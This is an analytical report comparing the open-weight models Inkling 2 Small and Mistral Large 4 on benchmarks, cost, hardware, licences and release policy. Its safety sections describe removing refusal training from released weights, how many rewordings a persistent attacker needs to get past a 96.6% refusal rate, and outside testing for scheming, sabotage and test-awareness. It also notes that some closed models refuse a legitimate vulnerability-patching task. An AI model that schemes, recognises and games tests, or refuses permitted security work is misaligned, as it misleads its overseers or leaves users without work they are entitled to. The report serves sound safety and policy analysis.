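In science, the lead almost certainly comes from physics. Mistral Large 4's science score of 13.0 is weighted 60% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% on CritPt. It could have scored at most 32.5% on CritPt, and only if it solved nothing on Terminal-Bench-Science. If it matched Inkling 2 Small on Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored about 24% on CritPt. Inkling 2 Small scored at least 30% on CritPt, and probably a good deal more. The science lead therefore depends mostly on 40 difficult physics problems, and is of very little use to a chemist or biologist choosing a model.

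Knowledge work may add nothing to the lead. This is surprising, because AA-Briefcase accounted for more of Inkling 2 Small's gain over Inkling-Small than any other test. But Mistral Large 4 is evidently good at office work too, and knowledge work is its best category by a clear margin.

Inkling 2 Small's AA-Briefcase rating is also uneven across its components. Artificial Analysis rates the model 1634 for the quality of its analysis and 1564 for presentation, both above its combined rating of 1527, so the yes-or-no checks must have pulled the combined rating down. The model's reports compare well with those of other models when a judge reads them side by side, but they fail half of the specific requirements, so anyone who uses it to prepare a board paper should check the figures.

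The comparison mixes two slightly different versions of the index. Raschka's figures come from version 5.0, while Artificial Analysis scored Inkling 2 Small on version 5.0.1, after regrading CritPt. Maier gives Mistral Large 4's score on version 5.0.1 as 26, the same as before, so the regrading can have changed its total by at most about half a point. Artificial Analysis still listed Mistral Large 4 at 26 in early December on version 5.0.2, which uses corrected automated tests for Terminal-Bench.

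### Other weights

The index weights are a matter of judgment, and different ones might put Mistral Large 4 first. The next table shows both models' scores under other weights. When coding has a weight of 50%, the other three categories share the rest equally. The leads are calculated before rounding.

| Weights | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as in version 5 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 4.6 |
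| The September weights | 32.5 to 33.1 | 28.1 | 4.4 to 5.1 |
| Coding 50% | 27.2 | 23.7 | 3.6 |
| Coding 100% | 20.5 | 18.9 | 1.6 |
| Coding 50%, with Mistral's reported coding results | 27.2 | 28.3 | −1.1 |

Inkling 2 Small stays ahead under every set of category weights as long as both models' results come from the index. Knowledge work is the only category in which Mistral Large 4 might lead, and only if Inkling 2 Small did very badly on GDP.pdf. Even then, reversing the order would require putting nearly three quarters of the total weight on knowledge work and all the rest on coding.

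Changing the weights within the coding category has more effect. If FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench were weighted equally, instead of 60% and 40%, Mistral Large 4 would lead in coding by 0.7 points on the category's 100-point scale. That still wouldn't put it first overall, even with coding at half of the index.

In the last row of the table, Mistral Large 4 moves ahead once coding has more than about 42% of the weight. That row uses the 19.7% from Cognition's version of FrontierCode and the 41% that Mistral Large 4 scored on Terminal-Bench in the Coding Agent Index, where each model works in a particular coding product. But the comparison is unfair to Inkling 2 Small, whose results come from the ordinary index harness or agree with results from it. A coding product might raise its score as well. Thinking Machines trained it with several harnesses, so it may gain less from any one of them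 than a model trained mainly with its developer's own harness, but that is a guess.

With the official weights, the lead is too large to be due to chance. If coding counts for 50% of the total, the lead shrinks and the margin of error widens to roughly 2 to 4 points, because more of the total depends on 66 terminal tasks. The ranking is therefore much less reliable for a programmer who cares mainly about coding than for someone who wants a general-purpose model.

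### Price and waiting time

Inkling 2 Small is also cheaper. The table includes Mistral Large 4 at medium effort because a customer might choose that setting to save money.

| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4, high | Mistral Large 4, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Cost per index task | $1.18 | $2.06 | $1.41 |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
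| Cached input price per million tokens | $0.03 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Output price per million tokens | $1.00 | $2.10 | $2.10 |

At high effort, Mistral Large 4 costs 75% more per task than Inkling 2 Small. At medium effort, it scores 8 points lower than Inkling 2 Small and still costs more.

The difference in cost per task comes entirely from the price list. Mistral charges 2.1 to 2.3 times as much as Thinking Machines for each kind of token. If Mistral Large 4 used as many tokens of each kind as Inkling 2 Small, a task would cost about $2.72. The actual cost of $2.06 suggests that it uses about a quarter fewer, provided a similar share of each model's input is cached. At Thinking Machines' prices, those tokens would cost roughly 90 cents. The lower token use matters to a company that plans to run the weights itself, since it won't pay either developer's prices.

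It's harder to say which model is faster. Artificial Analysis measured 20.0 minutes per index task for Mistral Large 4 at high effort in late November and 15.0 minutes in early December, at the same cost. The firm calculates this time by dividing output tokens by the provider's delivery speed, so the improvement probably came from faster servers.

Inkling 2 Small would have to produce about 167 tokens a second to finish its 150,000 output tokens in 15 minutes. According to Artificial Analysis, the smaller Inkling 2 Mini writes about 152,000 tokens per task in 9.0 minutes, which works out at 281 a second. Inkling 2 Small has about three times as many active parameters. If it were proportionally slower, a task would take about 28 minutes, but speed usually also depends on the servers and the number of users. The likely range therefore includes both of Mistral's times.

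Someone waiting at a keyboard may care more about the delay before the answer begins than about the total time. Mistral Large 4 reasons for an average of 46.5 seconds before the first word of its answer appears, or 30.1 seconds at medium effort. That delay is fine for a coding agent working in the background but annoying in a chat.

### Running the weights

The hardware comparison favors Inkling 2 Small more clearly than the price comparison does, because its advantage doesn't depend on anyone's pricing.

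| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 594 billion | About 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 49 billion |
| Memory for weights at one byte each | About 594 GB | About 1,050 GB |
| Memory for weights in a compact format | 393 GB | At least 525 GB at half a byte each |

Four Nvidia B200 chips can hold either model in its compact format, with more than 300 gigabytes left free for Inkling 2 Small and less than 200 for Mistral Large 4. A server needs this free memory to store records of the tasks it is working on. An agent that has read hundreds of thousands of tokens uses much more of it than a short conversation, so a company with many employees using agents at once could run out much sooner with Mistral Large 4.

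On a smaller budget, the difference determines whether the model can run. Inkling 2 Small takes up 393 gigabytes, so it fits in the largest version of Apple's M3 Ultra desktop, which has 512 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large 4 doesn't fit even at half a byte per weight. Fitting it would require storing the weights even less precisely, which would probably make its answers worse.

Inkling 2 Small also uses less computation per task. Mistral Large 4 probably needs around twice as much for a typical task, and therefore more electricity or more time. Judged by active parameters multiplied by output tokens, Mistral Large 4 would need less computation only if it wrote fewer than about 52,000 tokens, about a third as many as Inkling 2 Small. The cost figures suggest that it writes fewer tokens, but that the reduction is closer to a quarter than to two thirds.

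### Tests outside the index

On PMPP-Hard, the kernel-optimization test that Thinking Machines chose and ran itself, Mistral Large 4 solved an average of 50.25 of the 69 tasks, four fewer than Inkling 2 Small. GLM-5.3 came between them with 52.5, though it scores a point higher than Inkling 2 Small on the Intelligence Index.

This is weak evidence for Inkling 2 Small. By the same kind of estimate as before, chance could produce a difference of 5 to 10 tasks, depending on how much the four attempts at each task vary. The result does suggest that Mistral Large 4 programs well when given ten hours and a clear target, which fits its Terminal-Bench score.

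On DeepSWE, the software engineering test, Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1% and the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 61.7%. Mistral Large 4 had three extra weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview, so the released model might well have closed some of the gap. The two developers may also have used different harnesses or versions of the test.

Mistral's own evidence for Mistral Large 4 doesn't compare it directly with Inkling 2 Small, which came out a week after Mistral published that evidence. This applies to both the score of 48 on the Coding Agent Index and the tests in which human graders chose between two models' code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allows an indirect comparison. It scored almost twice as high as Mistral Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's run of FrontierCode, yet Mistral's graders preferred Mistral Large 4's answers 56% of the time. Even if they saw an older version of DeepSeek's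 model, a good FrontierCode score evidently doesn't guarantee that people will like the code. Inkling 2 Small's lead on FrontierCode therefore doesn't show that programmers would prefer it to Mistral Large 4.

The Intelligence Index is also a poor guide to cybersecurity performance. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks below Inkling 2 Small on it, but beats Mistral Large 4 on the Cyber Index. Mistral emphasizes that its model does legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals. Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one of the tests, in which a model reproduces a vulnerability and then patches it, because they refuse the task. A high score on that test therefore partly reflects the developer's policy on refusals, but that policy also affects how useful a model is to a security team. In an endorsement that Mistral published, the consulting firm Booz Allen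 said Mistral Large 4 found vulnerabilities about as reliably as other leading cyber models in the firm's internal test.

### Which model suits which user

Inkling 2 Small is the better choice for most people who want one open-weight model for varied work. It is at least level with Mistral Large 4 in nearly every category, costs less through its developer's service and needs less hardware. It best suits a company that wants to run many agents on its own servers. It is also good for research assistance, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, as long as the user can look elsewhere when the model doesn't answer.

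A team that mostly operates computers through a terminal has a good reason to choose Mistral Large 4, especially if it plans to use Mistral's own coding software. The model's higher price per task may not matter if it finishes nearly twice as many tasks. If a team tried every job once and discarded the failures, each finished job would cost about $9.00 with Inkling 2 Small and $8.24 with Mistral Large 4, based on the index's average costs and the Terminal-Bench success rates. These figures are only illustrative, because they use the average cost of an index task rather than the cost of a terminal task.

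Security teams should also try Mistral Large 4, because its developer trained it for their work and they can test themselves how often it refuses. A European company that works in several languages might prefer it too, because the model had multilingual training and the index relies on English. Before paying for the larger servers, such a company should test both models on a few dozen of its own documents, in the languages it uses.

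Customers who don't need the weights have little reason to choose Mistral Large 4 on price, since the closed model GPT-6 Luna scores 2 points higher at about a fourteenth of the cost.

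## What open weights meant for each model: release dates, licences and safety testing

Inkling 2 Small was a closed model for about six days. During that time, Thinking Machines let customers use and fine-tune it on Tinker, but they couldn't download the model or their own fine-tuned versions.

Waits like this are common. The table shows four models that their developers announced before publishing the weights.

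| Model | Introduced | Promised date for the weights | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 15 July | When testing was complete | 30 July | 15 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 27 October | 29 October | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 4 November | By 5 November | 12 or 13 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | The following week | About 11 November | About 6 days |

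The developers met all four promised release dates or missed them by a day or two. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported early on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Anyone could therefore download the strongest open-weight model by the day of the ranking, but very few could run a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters.

### Whether promised weights should count

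There is a reasonable case for ranking a model as open-weight before its weights are out. Developers have recently kept their promises to release weights, and the wait is short. The score also shows what open-weight developers can build, which is what many readers of a ranking want to know. Waiting until the weights are published can also penalise caution. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and one publishes its weights at once while the other spends two weeks on safety tests, the first company ranks ahead for those two weeks.

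The case against is stronger, mainly because the released model may differ from the one Artificial Analysis scored. Mistral trained its model for three more weeks after the preview, so the public could never download the version that scored 25. The released model was better in that case, but another could easily be worse, for instance if its developer responded to worrying test results by training it to refuse more security work.

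The licence may also be unknown. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that when Mistral opened its preview, it had said only that the licence would come at the end of October. On 6 October, people therefore could not yet judge how open the model would be. The article adds that many had feared stricter terms than the ones Mistral chose.

Thinking Machines promised to publish Inkling 2 Small's weights on the condition that outside safety tests were completed first. Under its release policy, some models may never have open weights. Anyone who counted Inkling 2 Small as open on 5 November was assuming that it would pass the tests.

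Mistral held first place for 7 days under one rule and 13 under the other. The choice of rule also explains why there are two very different figures for the gap between closed and open models when version 5 launched.

Artificial Analysis handled Inkling 2 Small fairly well by making its claim to first place conditional. It would be better to rank only models that people can download, list pending models separately with their promised release dates, and rerun a few tests on the files once they are released. The reruns would cost little compared with running the full index and would catch a case like Mistral's.

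### The licences

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence in use since 2004. It lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work permanently without paying. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work, but a user who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence. It gives no right to use the developer's trademarks and no warranty. A hosting company could therefore download Inkling 2 Small, fine-tune it and sell access in competition with Tinker without asking Thinking Machines.

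Thinking Machines released the first Inkling's weights under Apache 2.0, but a user on Hugging Face objected that they came with an acceptable use policy, which covered the weights as well as the company's service. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people may use the work for, so it is unclear how the policy and the licence fit together. Someone else has posted an independent copy of the files under Apache 2.0 without adding restrictions, but that doesn't settle whether the original policy still binds anyone who downloads the copy. A company that plans to build on Inkling 2 Small should check whether its files come with a similar policy.

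Mistral wrote its own licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Some reports call it a modified MIT licence, which is also accurate, because Mistral added an exception to the short, permissive MIT text. KIberblick explains that anyone may use, change, further train and pass on the model, commercially or not. But under the exception, in the licence's second paragraph, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

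The licence defines such a business as one in which outsiders reach a model through an API or hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Two activities are exempt:

- selling a product in which the model performs particular built-in functions
- forwarding requests to models that another company runs.

An accounting program that uses Mistral Large 4 to sort invoices clearly falls under the first exemption. A writing assistant that lets customers type whatever they like is much harder to classify, because the test is whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs" and the licence doesn't define "meaningful". KIberblick advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first.

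The exception seems to depend on the kind of company using the model as well as on what the company does with it. On a literal reading, a cloud provider that hosts other developers' models would need Mistral's permission even to use Mistral Large 4 for its own paid consulting work. KIberblick says that internal use is free in any case, but a large group with a hosting subsidiary might want Mistral to confirm that in writing.

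Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on, requires a separate agreement only from companies whose group revenue is at least $20 million. It also requires very large products to credit the model in their interface. These terms may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, since developers do change licences between versions.

| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
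| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Moonshot's own |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Nobody | Companies that sell access to hosted models, whatever their size | Only companies with group revenue of at least $20 million |
| Condition for passing on the weights | Include the licence and notices, mark changes | Include the licence notice | – |
| Credit in the product's interface | Not required | Not required | Required for very large products |

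Mistral's licence is the strictest of the three for a small hosting company. A European host with revenue of $5 million could sell access to Inkling 2 Small or Kimi K3 without permission, but would need an agreement with Mistral to sell access to its model. This fits awkwardly with Mistral's promotion of European independence in AI, which small European hosts could help provide.

The restriction also affects customers who don't plan to host the model for others. KIberblick reports that the standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most teams will have to rely on other people's servers. Mistral's licence requires every host to reach an agreement with Mistral first, whereas Apache 2.0 lets any host offer a model, and competition between hosts should push the price down towards the cost of running it. Customers can still run Mistral Large 4 themselves on rented servers,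 which doesn't appear to fall under the exception, but they need the staff to do it.

Mistral Large 3 had no such exception. The European Open Source AI Index, for which Liesenfeld writes, lists it under Apache 2.0. But in 2024 Mistral had released Codestral, a coding model, under a licence that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. It explained that other companies were building "high-margin products" with its models, sometimes without contributing to Mistral's own success, research and independence. The new licence addresses the same problem with a milder restriction, since only the businesses that compete most directly with Mistral's own service have to pay.

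### What the licences leave out

None of these licences requires a developer to publish its training data or training code. Developers often withhold one or the other, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in a survey of model licences by the AI company IntuitionLabs. Users therefore can't rebuild such a model from scratch, or check whether a particular book was in the training data.

Thinking Machines published a summary of the training data for the first Inkling. Willison found "almost nothing of interest in it" and thought the accompanying model card was much shorter than those of other American labs. AIAL, an Irish research group that grades such summaries, gave the summary a C+. Both judgments can be right, because a summary that covers most of the expected headings can earn a passing grade and still contain very little of interest to a programmer.

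For most companies, the missing training data matters less than the hosting terms. It matters more to researchers and to anyone who has to show a regulator or a court what went into a model. Mistral advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release", but this means that Mistral trained the model itself on European infrastructure. Customers cannot check what the training data contained.

### Thinking Machines' staged-release policy

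Thinking Machines Lab set out its approach to releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) on 31 July, the day after it published Inkling-Small. The paper starts from the premise that a release cannot be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain requests or switch the model off, but it cannot do either with an open model once thousands of people have copied the weights.

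Under the policy, a release therefore depends on two questions. The first is what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easy it is to use for them, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the rest of society is ready, which depends on factors such as how quickly organisations can fix vulnerable software and detect attacks. A model that is too risky to release this year might be acceptable next year without any changes, because defences have improved.

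Access can widen in stages, each with its own purpose:

1. Defenders get early access through a service, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The policy's example is Anthropic, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview after the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.
2. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The winners of a US government competition in automated cyber defence, for instance, fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.
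3. Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internal workings, which lets them study how it fails under controlled conditions.
4. The public gets access through a service that the developer monitors, so that the developer sees how people misuse the model before it gives up control.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

Tinker falls in the middle of this scheme, and Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in saying so. Customers can fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. The company acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access, but considers it less risky than open weights.

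The policy also states that defenders can prepare only by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access includes more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to be quick, because lessons about one model become less useful once a better one exists.

Anyone could use Inkling 2 Small on Tinker from the first day, while outside testing was still going on, and the weights followed about six days later. That was enough time to complete some tests and notice obvious misuse, but defenders can't have done much in that time to find weaknesses in widely used software, fix them and persuade people to install the fixes. The decision to release the weights must therefore have rested mainly on the model itself and on existing defences.

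The smaller Inkling 2 Mini apparently had no waiting period. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the downloadable files on 20 November, the day Thinking Machines released the model. This fits the policy, because Inkling 2 Mini scores well below Inkling 2 Small, whose weights were already public.

Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that the policy is still incomplete. The policy doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what result would stop a release. The company planned to publish more detailed criteria later. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a six-day interval was long enough by the company's standards.

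### Safety tests of the Inkling models

The outside tests planned for Inkling 2 Small included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. If Thinking Machines kept to its condition, it published the model only after the tests had finished and it had found the results acceptable.

The company's handling of the July models shows more clearly what it considers acceptable. It asked whether publishing their weights would add a material risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available, and it tested both models in three ways.

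Its own tests covered knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of offensive cybersecurity, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Other internal tests covered direct requests for harmful content, misuse of tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and audio. The harmless prompts matter because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. On all of these tests, the two models did about as well as other open-weight models.

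Four outside organisations had early access to the first Inkling.

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised it was being tested |

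The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. Such studies are especially important for open weights. Ordinary testing can't show whether a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question could answer it. Testers therefore train the model further to bring out any dangerous ability, then measure it. The result is closer to what a determined attacker could get from the published files.

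Thinking Machines concluded that the first Inkling was unlikely to add a material risk. That conclusion may not hold for Inkling 2 Small, which is much better at long tasks with tools. Its AutomationBench-AA score is nine times Inkling-Small's. An older model may have failed a dangerous task only because it lost track after a few dozen steps, so testers would need to repeat the agentic tests in particular.

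On the other hand, the comparison with existing models was probably easy to pass in November, because three Chinese open-weight models with higher scores on the Intelligence Index were already available. The index doesn't measure danger, but it would be surprising if Inkling 2 Small were far ahead of all three in a dangerous field.

This standard judges each release against earlier ones. If ten developers in turn each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Thinking Machines partly allows for this problem. It says that not exceeding existing dangers is "important but not sufficient", and it also considers whether features such as easy customisation would put harmful abilities within reach of more people. The assessment of whether defenders are ready could also set an absolute limit,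 if the company defined one.

### Mistral's refusal rate

Mistral's main published evidence on safety is a refusal rate. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. The requests came from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which contain harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks that a model would carry out with tools.

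| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

The lead over Kimi K3 is too small to mean much. Only part of each test concerns computers (JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking), so a few prompts could account for the lead. The difference from DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large and probably real. That difference also supports Mistral's case for releasing the weights, because anyone who wanted a model that refuses fewer harmful requests could already download one.

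A rate of 96.6% is less reassuring against a persistent attacker than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 rewordings of a request would have about a 50% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. But attackers can also learn from their failures, which this calculation leaves out.

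A more basic difficulty is that attackers and defenders often need the same work done. Stanciuc reports that some customers use Mistral Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own applications and report what they find. The same agents could be used on somebody else's application. Mistral says its model distinguishes defensive requests from malicious ones, but a model usually has to rely on the user to say who owns the system. The refusal tests mostly measure its responses to obviously malicious requests.

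According to KIberblick, Mistral said it had observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, but it published the weights anyway and said it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. KIberblick notes that people who run the weights themselves will get these improvements only if they install new versions. Legitimate users such as a hospital's security team may well update, but attackers have good reason to keep the October version.

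Mistral has also disclosed less about outside testing than Thinking Machines did in July. Stanciuc notes that Mistral described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. Booz Allen's endorsement is evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show that the model is safe to publish.

### When users can remove the safeguards

The main objection to both releases is that anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. They can do this on their own machines, where the developer can't detect it. On this view, Mistral's 96.6% applies to the model as Mistral published it and is little guide to the versions that attackers will use.

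Thinking Machines Lab accepts most of this. It calls refusal safeguards "shallow" and cites research showing that people can get around them with specially constructed text, or disable them by changing a small part of the model's internal processing. It also cites research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The company therefore assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards, and bases release decisions on what the model can do without them, which the fine-tuning study was designed to test. It adds that researchers discovered these weaknesses only because they could study open weights directly, so openness has helped safety research as well as attackers.

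Mistral's answer relies more on the benefits to defenders. A model that does security work without unnecessary refusals can help companies find and fix their own vulnerabilities, and they can run it without sending sensitive code to anyone else. This is a serious argument, particularly for organisations that closed models turn away. Whether it outweighs the help to attackers depends on which side puts the model to use faster, which Thinking Machines considers uncertain. Defenders have to find and repair many vulnerabilities, and an attacker needs only one that remains unrepaired. But defenders have their own source code, which attackers often lack.

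Better refusals still stop casual misuse by people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model, and they work normally on the developer's own service. They do much less to stop a capable criminal group, the case that worries security experts most.

In the longer term, developers might be able to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Thinking Machines cites research in which a model trained without certain material was harder to turn to harmful uses, even with further training, and kept its other abilities. The company calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out what its developer left out. The method seems more promising for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without much effect on how well a model writes software. But finding a vulnerability draws on the same knowledge as fixing one, and both companies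 trained their models heavily to write good code.

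## The open-weight field outside China and its distance from Chinese models

Inkling 2 Small led the open-weight models from outside China for about three weeks. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a larger model that almost certainly leads now. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead of both in early December.

### The models

The table lists the main open-weight models from outside China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters. Hugging Face counts 3 billion active parameters for Inkling 2 Mini. Including the repeated passes through its looped layers raises this to 5.4 billion. The size of Nvidia's model comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

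| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 26 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | – | – | 25 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 26 billion | 3 billion | 20 |
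| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 276 billion | 12 billion | 13 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 12 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI (US) | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 550 billion | 55 billion | – |

Mistral is the only developer in the table from outside the United States. In practice, "outside China" means American companies and one French one.

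Ergo, Beam and Nemotron 3 Ultra can still be placed roughly on the Intelligence Index, because Amazon (2026) published results for eight open-weight models on four of the index's nine tests, which together carry 45% of the weight. Amazon took the AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA results from public leaderboards and ran nearly all of the terminal tests itself. The next table converts the results on the four tests into index points.

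| Model | AA-Briefcase | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science | Index points from these tests | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 1672 | 73.3% | 63.3% | 35.7% | 24.1 | 46 |
| Ergo | 1615 | 70.0% | 46.2% | 21.3% | 19.7 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 1498 | 62.2% | 36.9% | 5.7% | 15.1 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1347 | 57.8% | 30.1% | 3.1% | 12.7 | 26 |
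| Inkling 2 Small | 1527 | 45.6% | 12.9% | 2.9% | 11.7 | 31 |
| Muse Spark Open | 1281 | 49.7% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 9.0 | 25 |
| Beam 1.0 | 976 | 48.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 6.6 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 879 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0 | – |

Ergo earns 8 more points than Inkling 2 Small from these four tests. It would fall behind on the whole index only if it earned fewer than 11 points from the other five tests. Every model in the table with a full score earns at least 13 from those five. If Ergo does about as well on them as Mistral Large 4 or Inkling 2 Small, its total would be between 33 and 39.

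Meta's Muse Spark Open does badly on agentic tasks, and Thinking Machines reports only 7.6% for it on FrontierCode 2.0. About 15 of its 25 points overall must therefore come from the four remaining tests, which cover factual knowledge, expert questions, physics and long documents. Inkling 2 Small also gets about 15 points from those four. The two models are roughly equal at answering difficult questions, and nearly all of the 6-point difference between them comes from agentic tasks.

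### How strong the evidence for Ergo is

Amazon compared its own model with its competitors, and the results of such comparisons depend a lot on who runs them. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Mistral put the preview of Mistral Large 4 just ahead of GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, the software engineering test, by 62% to 61%. Amazon measured 59.1% for the released Mistral model and 69.5% for GLM-5.3, which puts Mistral about 10 points behind. Amazon also measured 67.3% for Inkling 2 Small on DeepSWE, where Thinking Machines had reported 72.1%. Ergo's 74.2% is only about 2 points above the higher figure.

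Differences of that kind can't explain the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Ergo scores more than three times as high as Inkling 2 Small. Amazon reported 12.9% for Inkling 2 Small and the model's developer reported 13.1%, so Amazon doesn't seem to have handicapped the model on that test.

Amazon claims that Ergo beats every open-weight model it tested, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three private sets of tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses. On the main set, which tests software engineering, Ergo scored 65.4%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6% and Inkling 2 Small 51.3%. Amazon says it kept the data for these tasks out of training, which would rule out memorization, but engineers who build a model for their own company will naturally train it on similar work. Ergo is probably the better model for Amazon, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's table, and those tests are a better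 guide for everyone else.

Two outside rankings also place Ergo above Inkling 2 Small. Raschka puts Ergo first among American open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo leads Inkling 2 Small by 4 points on the Agent Arena Index, where it ranks fourth among open models and 32nd overall. With scores above 1,000, a 4-point lead is close to a tie, and the article reports that Inkling 2 Small is still better at general chat.

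Inkling 2 Small also beats Ergo, 88.4 to 86.2, on an older version of GDPval-AA, an office-work test that is no longer in the index. The test no longer separates models well. Nemotron 3 Ultra gets 78.7 even though it solves almost nothing on the terminal tests, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest closed models, scores below both Inkling 2 Small and Ergo.

### The succession of leaders since May

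At the end of April, when the top ten was all Chinese, the two best open-weight models from outside China were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. At least six models have led the non-Chinese field since the end of May.

| Leader | Took the lead | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 31 May, when Nvidia announced it | About six weeks |
| Inkling | 15 July | At most 15 weeks |
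| Muse Spark Open | By 27 October | At least two days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October | 13 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | About 11 November | About 20 days |
| Ergo | 1 December | Still leading in early December |

Nemotron 3 Ultra led when it was released, scoring 48 on the version of the index then in use, compared with 39 for Gemma 4 31B. By July, a new version had lowered Nemotron's score to 38, and Inkling had passed it with 41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 24.

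The lead changed at least once more between July and late October. By then Muse Spark Open was far ahead of Inkling, with 25 points on version 5 to Inkling's 12. Reflection AI's Beam may also have led for a while. Mistral was already comparing its preview with Beam on 6 October, and the four tests in Amazon's table alone give Beam more than half as many points as Inkling has in total.

Mistral claimed the lead outside China that same day, although its preview only tied with Muse Spark Open on version 5. If pending weights had counted, Mistral could have taken the lead three weeks earlier, but it would have shared that lead on the current tests.

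Testing a model, fine-tuning it and getting approval to use it can easily take longer than 20 days. The lead changes so quickly that a company insisting on the leading model would probably never finish. The lead has also moved between companies, with only Thinking Machines holding it twice, which suggests that any well-funded lab can catch up with the best non-Chinese open model.

### One point behind, or fifteen

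On 5 November, Inkling 2 Small was ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and 15 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The importance of each gap to a user depends on which models they can run.

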